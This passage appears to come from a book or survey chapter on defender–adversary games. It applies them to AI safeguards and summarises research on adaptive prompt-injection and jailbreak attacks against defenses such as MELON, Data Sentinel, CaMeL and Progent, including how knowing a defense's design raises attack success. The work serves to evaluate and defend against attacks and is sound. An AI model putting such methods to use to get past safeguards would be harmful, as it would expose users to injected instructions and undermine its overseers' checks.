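Deterrence depends on the adversary seeing the commitment and believing it. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that even slight errors in observation could eliminate the advantage of moving first. His argument applies to the app-review game from the previous section, in which a company gets 3 if it commits to thorough reviews and 2 if it can't commit.

Suppose the developer misreads the company's policy 5% of the time. A developer who is certain that reviews are thorough will treat any sign of light reviews as one of those errors and comply anyway. The company can then save money by reviewing lightly. The developer can foresee this, so if both sides use pure strategies, the only equilibrium is one where the company reviews lightly and the developer cuts corners.

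Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that mixed strategies restore the advantage. In the review game, if the company reviews thoroughly 95% of the time, a sign of light reviews is equally likely to be an error or the truth, and the developer can respond by complying about 44% of the time. After a sign of thorough reviews, the developer always complies. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior, and the company gets 2.94, almost the full 3. As errors become rarer, its payoff approaches 3. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) contains a similar result for Stackelberg's market, where the first firm keeps an advantage if the noise is small enough.

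But the bad equilibrium still exists. A developer who expects light reviews will dismiss signs of thorough ones, so a defender who wants to deter has good reason to make its commitment easy to verify. Noise matters less where Korzhyk and colleagues' condition holds, because the announced strategy there already suits an adversary who sees nothing.

A defender who wants to deter must also decide whether to reveal where it will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding as an example. Take a 100-mile road with ten police cars, each watching one mile, and a $200 fine. If the police hide their locations, a speeding driver faces an average fine of $20 per mile. Someone who values speeding at $15 a mile obeys the limit everywhere, and someone who values it at $25 speeds everywhere. If the police announce their locations, both drivers slow down for those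 ten miles and speed on the other ninety. Hiding is therefore much better against the first driver, but announcing is better against the second, who slows down for ten miles instead of none.

Lazear's main subject is exams. Students who find learning hard are like the second driver. A school should tell them exactly what the test will cover, so that they have enough incentive to learn at least that much. Students who learn easily learn more when the school is vaguer about what the test will cover.

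The argument for announcing locations is therefore strongest when hidden enforcement is too thin to deter anyone, and weaker when the adversary can switch targets. The second driver was going to speed on the other ninety miles anyway, but an adversary with a single attack who learns that the defender is checking A will attack B instead. Announcing then helps only if the defender minds an attack on B much less than one on A.

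### When hiding a classifier hurts honest people

Everyone a classifier judges has some reason to learn how it works, including people with nothing to hide. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider a bank that decides on loans. Applicants can improve their scores in ways unrelated to repayment, such as holding several credit cards. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers that anticipate this behavior, and most earlier work assumed that applicants know the classification rule.

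Suppose the bank wants to lend to people with an unaltered score of at least 60, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points to get a loan. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 70, everyone who starts at 60 or above reaches it, nobody else does, and the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank hides the bar, and applicants infer from their friends' results that it is 69 instead of 70. Qualified applicants who start below 69 raise their scores to exactly 69, and the bank rejects them. Those who start between 69 and 70 think they already pass, so they don't raise their scores, and the bank rejects them too. This one-point error makes the bank reject every qualified applicant who started between 60 and 70.

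Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the resulting change in the bank's error rate,

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f,\hat f) - \text{err}(f,f),$$

where f is the bank's classifier and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, and the second is the rate when they respond to the real rule. They prove that every applicant whose result changes is someone the bank would have approved if it had published the rule. Some of those applicants may be unqualified people who would have gamed their way in, so the price can be negative. But it is positive when the affected group is large enough, and in experiments with real loan requests it could be quite large.

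By hiding the rule, the bank no longer knows how people will respond. If it can predict their estimate of the rule, it can design the classifier around that estimate. The rule may also not stay secret. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

Secrecy is also unfair to equally qualified people who know less about the rule, whereas publishing it gives everyone the same information. In the loan experiments, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues, who found that unequal access to past decisions can lead to unfair outcomes between groups.

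These results carry over only partly to misuse filters. The bank wants qualified applicants to succeed, whereas an AI company benefits when an adversary misjudges its filter. But the filter also screens honest users. A nurse who doesn't know why it blocked a question about a drug might reword the question so that it looks even more suspicious, while a colleague who knows which phrasings work gets better help with the same need.

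### Outside testing and partial disclosure

Disclosure also lets people other than the adversary find a safeguard's flaws. An adversary who finds one has no reason to report it. Honest users may not be able to tell a hidden restriction from an ordinary failure, which is part of why Anthropic's covert limits on Fable 5 were contentious. Publishing a safeguard can get its flaws corrected before anyone exploits them, but only if outsiders test it and the defender fixes what they find.

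An announced policy is also easier to evaluate. Anyone can calculate that the 2/3 mixture loses 4/3 in the two-channel game, however much the adversary learns about the odds. The loss from a secret check on A could be 1 or 2, depending on what the adversary knows. Evaluators face the same uncertainty with AI defenses that rely on hidden test prompts, since a good result may just mean that nobody has found the prompt yet.

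The defender can reveal only part of its choice. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) analyzes games in which the follower learns only which group of actions the leader's choice belongs to. Even dividing the actions into two groups can be better for the leader than revealing the exact action or nothing. Similarly, the defender in the two-channel game should announce only the odds, if it announces anything, and keep each draw secret, as Kerckhoffs advised for keys. The defender can easily replace a leaked draw before the next attack, but it can't easily replace a classifier whose blind spot has leaked.

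## Theory: how fast a defender must update to stop being the first mover

A defender who can replace a broken safeguard limits how long the adversary benefits from breaking it. Suppose an adversary needs B hours to find a way past a safeguard, and the defender needs R hours to notice and repair it. If each repair forces the adversary to start over, the system is exposed for R/(B + R) of the time. With B = 100 and R = 24, that is 19%. If better tools cut the search to 10 hours and the defender still takes a day, the share rises to 71%. Cutting the repair time to 2 hours brings it back down to 17%. The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so a defender who repairs faster than last year is still worse off if the adversary's search time has fallen by a larger factor.

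This calculation assumes that every repair holds and that each break takes as long to find as the last. If half of all repairs fail, and each failure adds another 24 hours, the average exposure per break doubles to 48 hours and the share of time exposed rises from 19% to 32%. If repairs hold but the adversary learns the safeguard and finds each break in half the time of the last, the share rises from 19% in the first cycle to 79% in the fifth. If each break instead takes twice as long as the last, the share falls to 1.5% by the fifth cycle. Developers hope for this slowdown when they retrain a model on new jailbreaks.

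An adversary may also keep searching while the current break still works. If each repair closes only the break in use, the system is then exposed 24% of the time instead of 19%. With a 10-hour search and a 24-hour repair, the adversary finds breaks faster than the defender closes them, so the system is always exposed after the first break.

Exposure time is only a rough measure of harm. Someone running a scam needs continuing access, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer can get it in the first few minutes.

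### When every update has a cost

The simple cycle also ignores what repairs cost, such as the extra harmless requests that Anthropic's replacement hacking filter blocked. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, include a cost in a game where a defender and an adversary compete for control of a resource such as a password. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move. The defender's move might be resetting the password, and the adversary's might be stealing it. Neither sees the other's moves, and they learn who had control only by moving themselves. Each player's payoff is

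$$\beta_i = \gamma_i - k_i\,\alpha_i,$$

where γ<sub>i</sub> is the share of time player i is in control, α<sub>i</sub> is how often they move, and k<sub>i</sub> is the cost of a move, measured in time in control.

Suppose each move subtracts the equivalent of 1 hour of control from the defender's payoff and 1.5 hours from the adversary's. If both move at regular intervals from a random starting time, then in the Nash equilibrium the defender moves every 3 hours and the adversary every 4.5. The defender is in control two thirds of the time. After subtracting moves, its payoff is 1/3 and the adversary's is 0.

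The defender does better by committing to a reset rate that the adversary knows. If it resets slightly more often than once every 3 hours, an adversary who breaks in at a random moment keeps control for less than 1.5 hours on average. That is too little to make the attack worthwhile, so the adversary gives up and the defender's payoff rises to nearly 2/3.

This pace is no longer enough if the adversary can learn when the last reset happened, for example by checking whether a stolen password still works. When resets are regular, knowing the time of one reveals the whole schedule, so the adversary can move right after each reset and stay in control almost all the time. To deter this, the defender has to reset more often than every 1.5 hours, and its payoff falls back to just under 1/3.

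The defender can instead reset at random times. If the times between resets follow an exponential distribution, a reset is equally likely in the next minute however long ago the last one happened. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that learning about past resets then doesn't help the adversary, who does best by attacking at regular intervals or giving up. When moves cost both players the same, this keeps the defender in control about a quarter of the time, for a payoff of 0.13, whereas regular resets give it at most 0. In the example where attacks cost 1.5 times as much as resets, exponential timing does no better than fast regular resets. But in simulations with the same cost ratio, the defender got a payoff of 0.63 by waiting a fixed time after each reset, then a random time before the next.

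Passwords fit this game better than misuse filters do, because a new password makes the stolen one useless, while a retrained filter may still miss some of the attacks it missed before. The game also assumes that a player controls either all of the resource or none of it. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to include insiders, keeps this rule, but a jailbreak may give only partial control, working on one subject and failing on another.

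### Who is in effect the leader

How often a defender updates, relative to its adversaries, can determine which side is the leader, or first mover. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can write messages that get past it, so the filter's owner is the leader. But if the owner retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, a message that beats today's filter will spend most of the week facing filters that have adapted to it. The spammers should then choose the message that will do best after the owner has responded, which makes them the leaders.

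Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, if one side updates much faster than the other, their learning converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading. In the two-channel game, for example, a defender limited to pure strategies loses 2 as the leader and nothing as the follower.

In other games, either side may prefer to commit first, and sometimes both prefer the same order. Suppose a bank predicts an outcome from a score that applicants can inflate by up to two standard deviations. If the bank commits first, applicants inflate as much as they can, so the bank gives the score only a fifth of the weight it would give an honest one. If applicants commit first, they inflate by only one standard deviation, because going further would make the bank trust the score less. The bank then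 gives the score half the weight of an honest one. In the units of Zrnic and colleagues' model, the applicants' gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the bank's loss from manipulation falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

The defender may have to update much faster than the adversary. In one set of Zrnic and colleagues' simulations, the faster side made 200 updates for every one by the slower side. They also assume the defender can measure how fast the other side adapts and choose its own speed accordingly.

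An AI company faces adversaries who work at different speeds. Someone who rewords a blocked request can try again within a minute, so a company that retrains its filter every few weeks still moves first. The same company may move second against a group that needs many months to develop a universal jailbreak.

### Learning from a series of adversaries

Frequent updating also gives the defender a chance to learn what adversaries want, which the defender already knows in the basic security game. In *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015), the defender chooses new coverage probabilities in each of T rounds. An adversary of one of k known types sees the probabilities and attacks whichever of n targets is best for that type. The defender doesn't know which type will come next.

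Balcan and colleagues measure the defender's performance by its regret. This is the difference between what it would have earned by using the best single set of probabilities throughout, chosen with hindsight, and what it earned on average by learning:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} U_d\big(b_{a_t}(p^*),p^*\big) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_d\big(b_{a_t}(p_t),p_t\big)\right]$$

Here p<sub>t</sub> is the coverage in round t, p\* is the best fixed coverage in hindsight, a<sub>t</sub> is the adversary's type, and b<sub>a<sub>t</sub></sub>(p) is the target that this type attacks when the coverage is p. U<sub>d</sub> is the defender's payoff.

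If the defender finds out each adversary's type after the attack, its regret can be kept to the order of

$$\sqrt{T n^2 k \log(nk)}.$$

If it sees only which target was attacked, the bound is of the order of

$$T^{2/3}\, n k \log^{1/3}(nk).$$

Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. To halve the bound on that average, the defender needs four times as many rounds in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

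Low regret doesn't guarantee low losses. In the original two-channel game, the best fixed mixture loses 4/3 per attack, so a defender with zero regret would still lose that much.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the possible types in advance. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a game in which the defender loses 1 per round unless it lures the adversary to a harmless target. Each adversary chooses that target only if one coverage probability falls within a certain range. Each new range is half of the previous one, and the defender can't predict which half. It guesses wrong half the time however long it learns, so it loses T/2 on average over T rounds. With hindsight, any probability in the final range would have worked in every round. New kinds of jailbreak could put an AI company in a similar position, since its experience with the old kinds may not help it decide where to set the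 filter next.

A defender can also have reason to update less often while it is learning. Balcan and colleagues point out that one suitable algorithm keeps the same coverage for roughly √T rounds at a time. This gives adversaries time to observe a new policy and settle on a response, so the defender doesn't base its updates on their early mistakes. Some steps of Balcan and colleagues' own method take exponential time. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) proposes a more efficient algorithm.

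### Adversaries who mislead a learning defender

People can exploit a system that reacts to them. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the platform's algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

Balcan and colleagues assume that each adversary chooses the target that is best for them in the current round. But in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022), Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues note that an adversary who expects to return may accept a worse result now to mislead the defender and do better later. The poacher in Gan and colleagues' example does this by hiding how much they value area 1.

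*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that this kind of deception normally makes learning useless. The defender ends up with its maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff, which it could have calculated from its own payoffs alone.

The modified channel game shows how this can happen. An unchecked attack on A costs the defender twice as much as one on B, but the adversary values both equally. A defender who learns the adversary's values checks A just over half the time and loses about 1 on average. But suppose the adversary acts, while the defender is learning, as if A were worth twice as much as B. The defender concludes that the game is zero-sum and checks A two thirds of the time. The adversary can then attack B, which succeeds two thirds of the time, and the defender loses 4/3 on average, the same as if it hadn't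 tried to learn.

The defender can remedy this by committing in advance to a policy for using what it learns, designed so that attackers gain nothing by pretending. Shifting the ranger's patrols slightly, as described earlier, is one such policy. Sometimes the defender should ignore what it seems to have learned. In another of Gan and colleagues' examples, a leader who tailors its strategy to each type of follower gets almost no utility, because one type imitates the other, while a leader who treats both types the same gets 0.5. Finding the best policy is manageable in the security games studied in the 2019 paper on learning defenders. In Stackelberg games generally, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, though the problem becomes tractable when the number of types is small and fixed.

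A company that relaxes its filter wherever it sees few attacks gives adversaries a similar reason to hold back.

### Giving defenders a head start

An AI company's release decisions also affect how quickly other defenders can respond. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the company as the leader in a three-player game. The company can commit to a window of W weeks in which defenders have the new model and adversaries have only the previous one, release the model to everyone immediately, or release it to nobody.

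The defender and the adversary then race over each flaw. The adversary has to find it and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. Users take about nine weeks to install the patch once it ships, and the adversary can study it to learn how to attack those who haven't installed it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has.

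With the success rates that Landolt and colleagues use for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an adversary working on one flaw needs about 7 weeks on average to produce an exploit, and a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the adversary has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about 12 weeks, so on average the patch ships first.

Giving both sides better AI models doesn't help the defender much. In the full model, when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed. When the adversary was limited to Opus 4.6, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses fell by more than a quarter.

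The company's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. Its best early-access window was 24 weeks for two flaws and 12 weeks for one. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates to reflect uncertainty, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which models they compared. They connect this to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

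The 24-week figure is much less certain than the case for some early access. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one from the part of the range where an intermediate window is best. GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates from test results while role-playing five security experts. Landolt and colleagues say that their model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

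They also leave competition between AI companies to future work. If a rival released an equally capable model in week 10, the defenders' head start would end then, even if the first company had committed to 24 weeks.

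## Laboratory attacks on AI defenses that stay fixed

Game theorists usually assume that an adversary will find the best response to a fixed defense. Researchers first tested how easily this happens on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. An adversary usually finds such changes by calculating the gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference, seven of which worked by making the gradient missing or misleading. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly by estimating the gradient in other ways. Researchers then began testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. But in *On Adaptive Attacks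 to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they chose, using only well-known tools. They found that many researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. The developers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth never replied.

### Twelve defenses for language models

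Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers have neglected this lesson, because they mostly test new defenses with static attacks. Their October 2025 paper covers twelve defenses against jailbreaks, where the user is the adversary, and prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in something an honest user's AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An agent that obeys the hidden instructions might send the user's private files to a stranger.

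The twelve defenses fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds wording that an algorithm has optimized to prevent jailbreaks.
- **Training.** The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the main model on examples of attacks.
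- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers that look for attacks in what the model reads or writes.
- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test to find out whether untrusted text has taken control of the model.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks that seemed most promising for each defense. In their search attack, a language model proposed several versions of the injected text, and the researchers tried each one on the defended system. Another model graded the results, and the first model used the grades and the system's output to write better versions. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and against filters it could also use the filter's confidence score. In a second attack, the attacking model started with the published description of the defense and was trained further by trial and error. A third attack used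 gradients, which requires full access to the model, and they used it only against RPO.

They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know whether a defense was in place.

The search and the contest both used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with each defense and how often attacks succeeded in a subset of 80 scenarios. The static attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

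| Defense | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
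| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search succeeded over 95% of the time. The 1% figure overstates Spotlighting's protection because it comes from a model that already had Meta-SecAlign's training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the static attack. RPO did no better against jailbreaks, with attack success rates of 96% and 98%.

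The trained models also failed. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the attacking model succeeded in every test.

PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but the agent using it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this much resistance if tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

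The underlying model mattered at least as much as the defense. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, and the search did worse against GPT-5 Mini than against Gemini in every row of the table. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome this but didn't test it.

Human contestants did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

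### What secrecy was worth

The MELON defense runs the agent twice, first normally and then with a dummy instruction, such as a request for a summary, in place of the user's request. The agent reads the same outside material both times. If it tries to take the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from that material, so MELON blocks the action. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this defense with four static attacks on GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on average without a defense and 0.24% of the time with MELON.

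Zhu and colleagues also show mathematically that MELON's chance of missing an attack falls exponentially as it uses more different dummy instructions, provided the attack makes the agent act similarly in both runs on average. But an adversary who knows about the second run can try to make the agent act differently in it.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. They first ran the search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with no information about the defense. It succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the normal run. When the attacking model was also given MELON's published design and code, it quickly learned to write such injections on purpose, and the success rate rose to 95%. Without any defense, the rate was 100%. Across 80 scenarios, MELON would therefore stop about 19 attacks if the attacker didn't know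 its design, but only 4 if it did.

So most of MELON's protection against the search came from secrecy, but even with secrecy MELON failed about three quarters of the time. The uninformed search could still learn from the outcome of each attempt, like an adversary who watches a secret pattern until they can predict it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison covers only one model and the search's results vary a lot between runs.

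Participants in the contest didn't know about MELON, and it sometimes made each attempt much less likely to succeed. The share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 1.9% to 2.4% on one version of GPT-5. These rates are hard to interpret because the contest rewarded short injections, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

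The test of Data Sentinel provides less evidence about secrecy. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of an attack. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model got past this check in every case. But the attacking model's score during training depended partly on how likely the separate model was to repeat the key, so it had feedback from the part of the defense that was supposed to be hidden.

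### What the attacks leave open

Nasr and colleagues gave the adversary ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. In their view, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of commercial chips isn't secure. This is a reasonable standard for a defense that claims to stop attacks altogether, but a company may still benefit from one that makes attacks expensive.

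The adversary also faced no penalty for failing. In the Gemini scenarios where the search beat PIGuard, the median number of attempts before the first success was 46. A defender who blocked the adversary after 40 failures would have prevented at least half of those successes, reducing the success rate from 71% to about 35% or less. With no defense, the median was 13, so the cutoff would have to come much sooner to have the same effect.

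The value of a cutoff depends on how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so some cases apparently take many more attempts to break than others.

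An attacker who plants text on a web page is harder to shut out than a user whose account can be closed, because the attacker can practice on their own copy of an agent. Practicing on a different model may help less. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large public contest that showed significant barriers to transferring injections between open models and the leading commercial ones.

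Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense alone. They say their attacks also get past combinations of filters, but the detailed results cover only a few pairings. The search succeeded 96% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign model alone and 64% when PIGuard was added. None of the tests included offline monitoring.

None of this makes the static tests adequate, and even a good adaptive test can only, in Nasr and colleagues' words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports such a result with an adaptive attack called PISmith. For most combinations of model and defense, PISmith never got the partial successes it needed to start learning. The paper declines to count this as evidence of robustness.

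### Newer models and stronger attacks

The gap between static and adaptive results has persisted in 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found it again for existing defenses on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who helped develop StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, also acknowledged the problem in *SecOPD* (2026), written with Peng, Lian and colleagues. They retested Meta-SecAlign's method on a newer model. A simple adaptive attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time, so the defense looked effective, but PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model for each defense, succeeded 94% of the time.

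In training with their replacement, SecOPD, the model answers a request that contains an injection, and a copy of the original model sees the same request without it. The copy then rates each word of the answer by how likely it would have been to write that word. Training can then discourage the part of the answer that follows the injection while keeping the part that helps the user. PISmith's success rate fell to 9%, even with ten attempts per case, and the model's average score on ordinary tasks didn't change.

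This is much better than Meta-SecAlign's result, but the 9% comes from tests where the model only wrote text. For agents that use tools, Peng and colleagues report results only for a static attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time. SecOPD also needs the surrounding system to label which text is trusted, and it doesn't address jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break it.

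Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* how much the strength of an attack can matter. They note that static attacks stopped working on leading models in 2025 and that recent Gemini models resist over 99% of the injections reused from a large human contest. But people wrote those injections for earlier models, so they are also static attacks when used against a new one.

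Kurakin and colleagues instead used 16 AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target model, Gemini 4 Argon, take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. This tests whether the model follows injected instructions at all, although a model might be less likely to follow a dangerous one. When the agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the target resisted every attack within 150 attempts. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted 87% of attacks within 150 attempts and 66% within the full 320. Google's additional defenses outside the model were switched off.

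The attacks also improved when the agents could learn from one scenario to the next. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon and attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to break 35% of scenarios within 150 attempts when they started each one without a record of past successes. When they could add each success to a shared database of strategies, they failed to break only 5%. A fixed defense gives an adversary time to build such a record.

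Hiding information from attackers helped here too. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 92% of attacks by agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash when the agents could read its reasoning, and 100% when they couldn't. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the target, it resisted 61% of attacks with its reasoning visible and 73% with it hidden.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left out one important group of defenses, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection would certainly fail against such a system because it would arrive too late to change the plan. Their results therefore don't show that every kind of fixed defense fails.

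CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but can't give instructions to the first. An injection can still change that information, for example by supplying a false address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of information came from and checks it against a set of rules before any action.

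CaMeL's protection makes an agent less useful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers found a much larger drop. In the tests described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its rules were on, but the number of tasks it completed collapsed. With the rules off, some injections succeeded.

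Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. The list is a fixed barrier, but a language model writes and updates it, so they designed an injection to get the model to permit a harmful action. Without Progent, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. The share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%.

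This evidence is encouraging but weak. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds this type of security tool, used a small model and a single handwritten attack. They suggest that disguising the injection to fool the permission-writing model may have made the agent less likely to obey it. They didn't try an automated search for attacks, or an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take.

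*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an automated adversary that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. The adversary eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test favored the filter, because the defender knew exactly which secrets to look for.

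Outside controls also have to suit the system they protect. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adaptations of Progent and of CaMeL's central idea on agents that run commands on a computer, and neither measurably reduced successful attacks. The researchers caution that this applies only to their own adaptations. Controls on actions also can't stop an injection that does its damage through what the agent writes, such as a misleading summary for its user. In Zhu and colleagues' own analysis of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% worked this way.

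## Laboratory tests of AI defenses that randomize, hide or retrain

The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked stayed fixed throughout. Other researchers have tested defenses that change or hide something. Most studies of randomization use image classifiers, and most studies of retraining use misuse filters.

### Choosing a classifier at random

Randomizing helps in the two-channel game because no single attack gets past both checks. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made a similar case for image classifiers in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. In their zero-sum game, the defender picks a classifier and the adversary alters pictures slightly to change their labels. Against a fixed classifier, the adversary pushes pictures near the boundary between two labels just over it. The defender's best response is to relabel the strip where those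 pictures land, which gives the adversary a reason to push them somewhere else. Pinot and colleagues prove that if the adversary incurs even a small penalty for changing pictures, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, so one side can always do better by switching. They also prove that for each individual classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) adds that if both sides can randomize, the defender's guaranteed loss is the same whether it commits first or second. In theory, the right random mix of defenses removes the first-mover disadvantage here too.

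Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the first on altered pictures, a common defense called adversarial training, and the second on pictures altered to fool the first. Under attack, the mixture labeled 55% of pictures correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out when such a gain is possible. The best case for the defender is a picture on which two classifiers both have a weakness, but no single change exploits both. The adversary then has to guess which classifier will run. If R is the error rate under attack,

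$$R(\text{mixture}) = \text{average } R(\text{members}) - \text{gap},$$

where the gap measures how much this guessing costs the adversary. For two classifiers and a fair coin, the gap is half the share of pictures on which the adversary has to guess. Suppose one classifier errs on 40% of attacked pictures and the other on 50%. The mixture beats the better classifier only if the adversary has to guess on more than 10% of pictures. If the same changes always fool both, the gap is zero and the defender should just use the better one.

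Pinot and colleagues' mixture doesn't seem to have had a large enough gap. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the original attack suited mixtures badly because it followed the gradient of the two classifiers' average error, which can lead to a change that fools neither. Their attack works through the classifiers one at a time and rejects any step that would raise the mixture's expected accuracy. In one of their tests, a mixture built by the same method scored 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under the new one, while the first classifier alone scored 45.7%. The mixture also did worse than its first classifier with four other network designs.

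Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each correctly labeled about 87% of pictures altered to fool one of the others, but none withstood changes aimed at itself. If every attack worked only against its intended target, choosing among the three at random would give an accuracy of about 58%. The new attack reduced accuracy to 14.9%, so it must have found many changes that fooled at least two of them at once.

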